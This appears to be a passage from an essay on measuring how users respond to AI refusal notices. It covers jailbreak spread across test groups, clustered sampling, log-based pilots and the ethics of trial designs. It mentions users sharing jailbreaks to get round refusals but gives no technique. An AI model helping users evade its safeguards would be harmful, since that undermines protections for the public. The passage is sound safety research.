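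Users talk to each other, which complicates the comparison. If someone who saw the irritating notice found a jailbreak and posted it, people in every group could copy it. Persistence might then rise from 5% to 7% in one group and from 6% to 8% in the other. The company would still see a difference of one point and would miss the general rise that the notice had caused. It could reduce this problem by giving everyone in the same organisation or country the same notice, though jailbreaks posted on public forums would still spread between groups. It would also need a larger sample, because people in one organisation tend to behave alike and so each adds less information. With 20 blocked users per organisation and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 61,000 per group.

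The company would need outside data to find out where departing users went. A browsing panel like the one Brown and colleagues used could track some of them, but not those who downloaded a model to run at home.

A company could run a cheaper pilot on its existing logs by finding near-identical requests that its model refused in different words, then comparing what the users did next across all their conversations. Kireyev points out that his method works for any feature of a reply that varies by chance, including its length. The pilot would be less reliable than a proper experiment, and it would not work for a classifier that always shows the same notice.

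Kireyev also explains that companies can't ethically randomise whether to refuse, because they would have to answer dangerous requests on purpose. Varying only the notice avoids that, but some users may still get a notice the company suspects is worse. The company should therefore leave out people who seem to be in distress, and stop the trial early if one version clearly leads to more dangerous answers. Including a group with a hidden safeguard would also be a problem, since its members would be relying on answers the company had secretly weakened. They could agree to this in advance, but then they would know to look for the safeguard.
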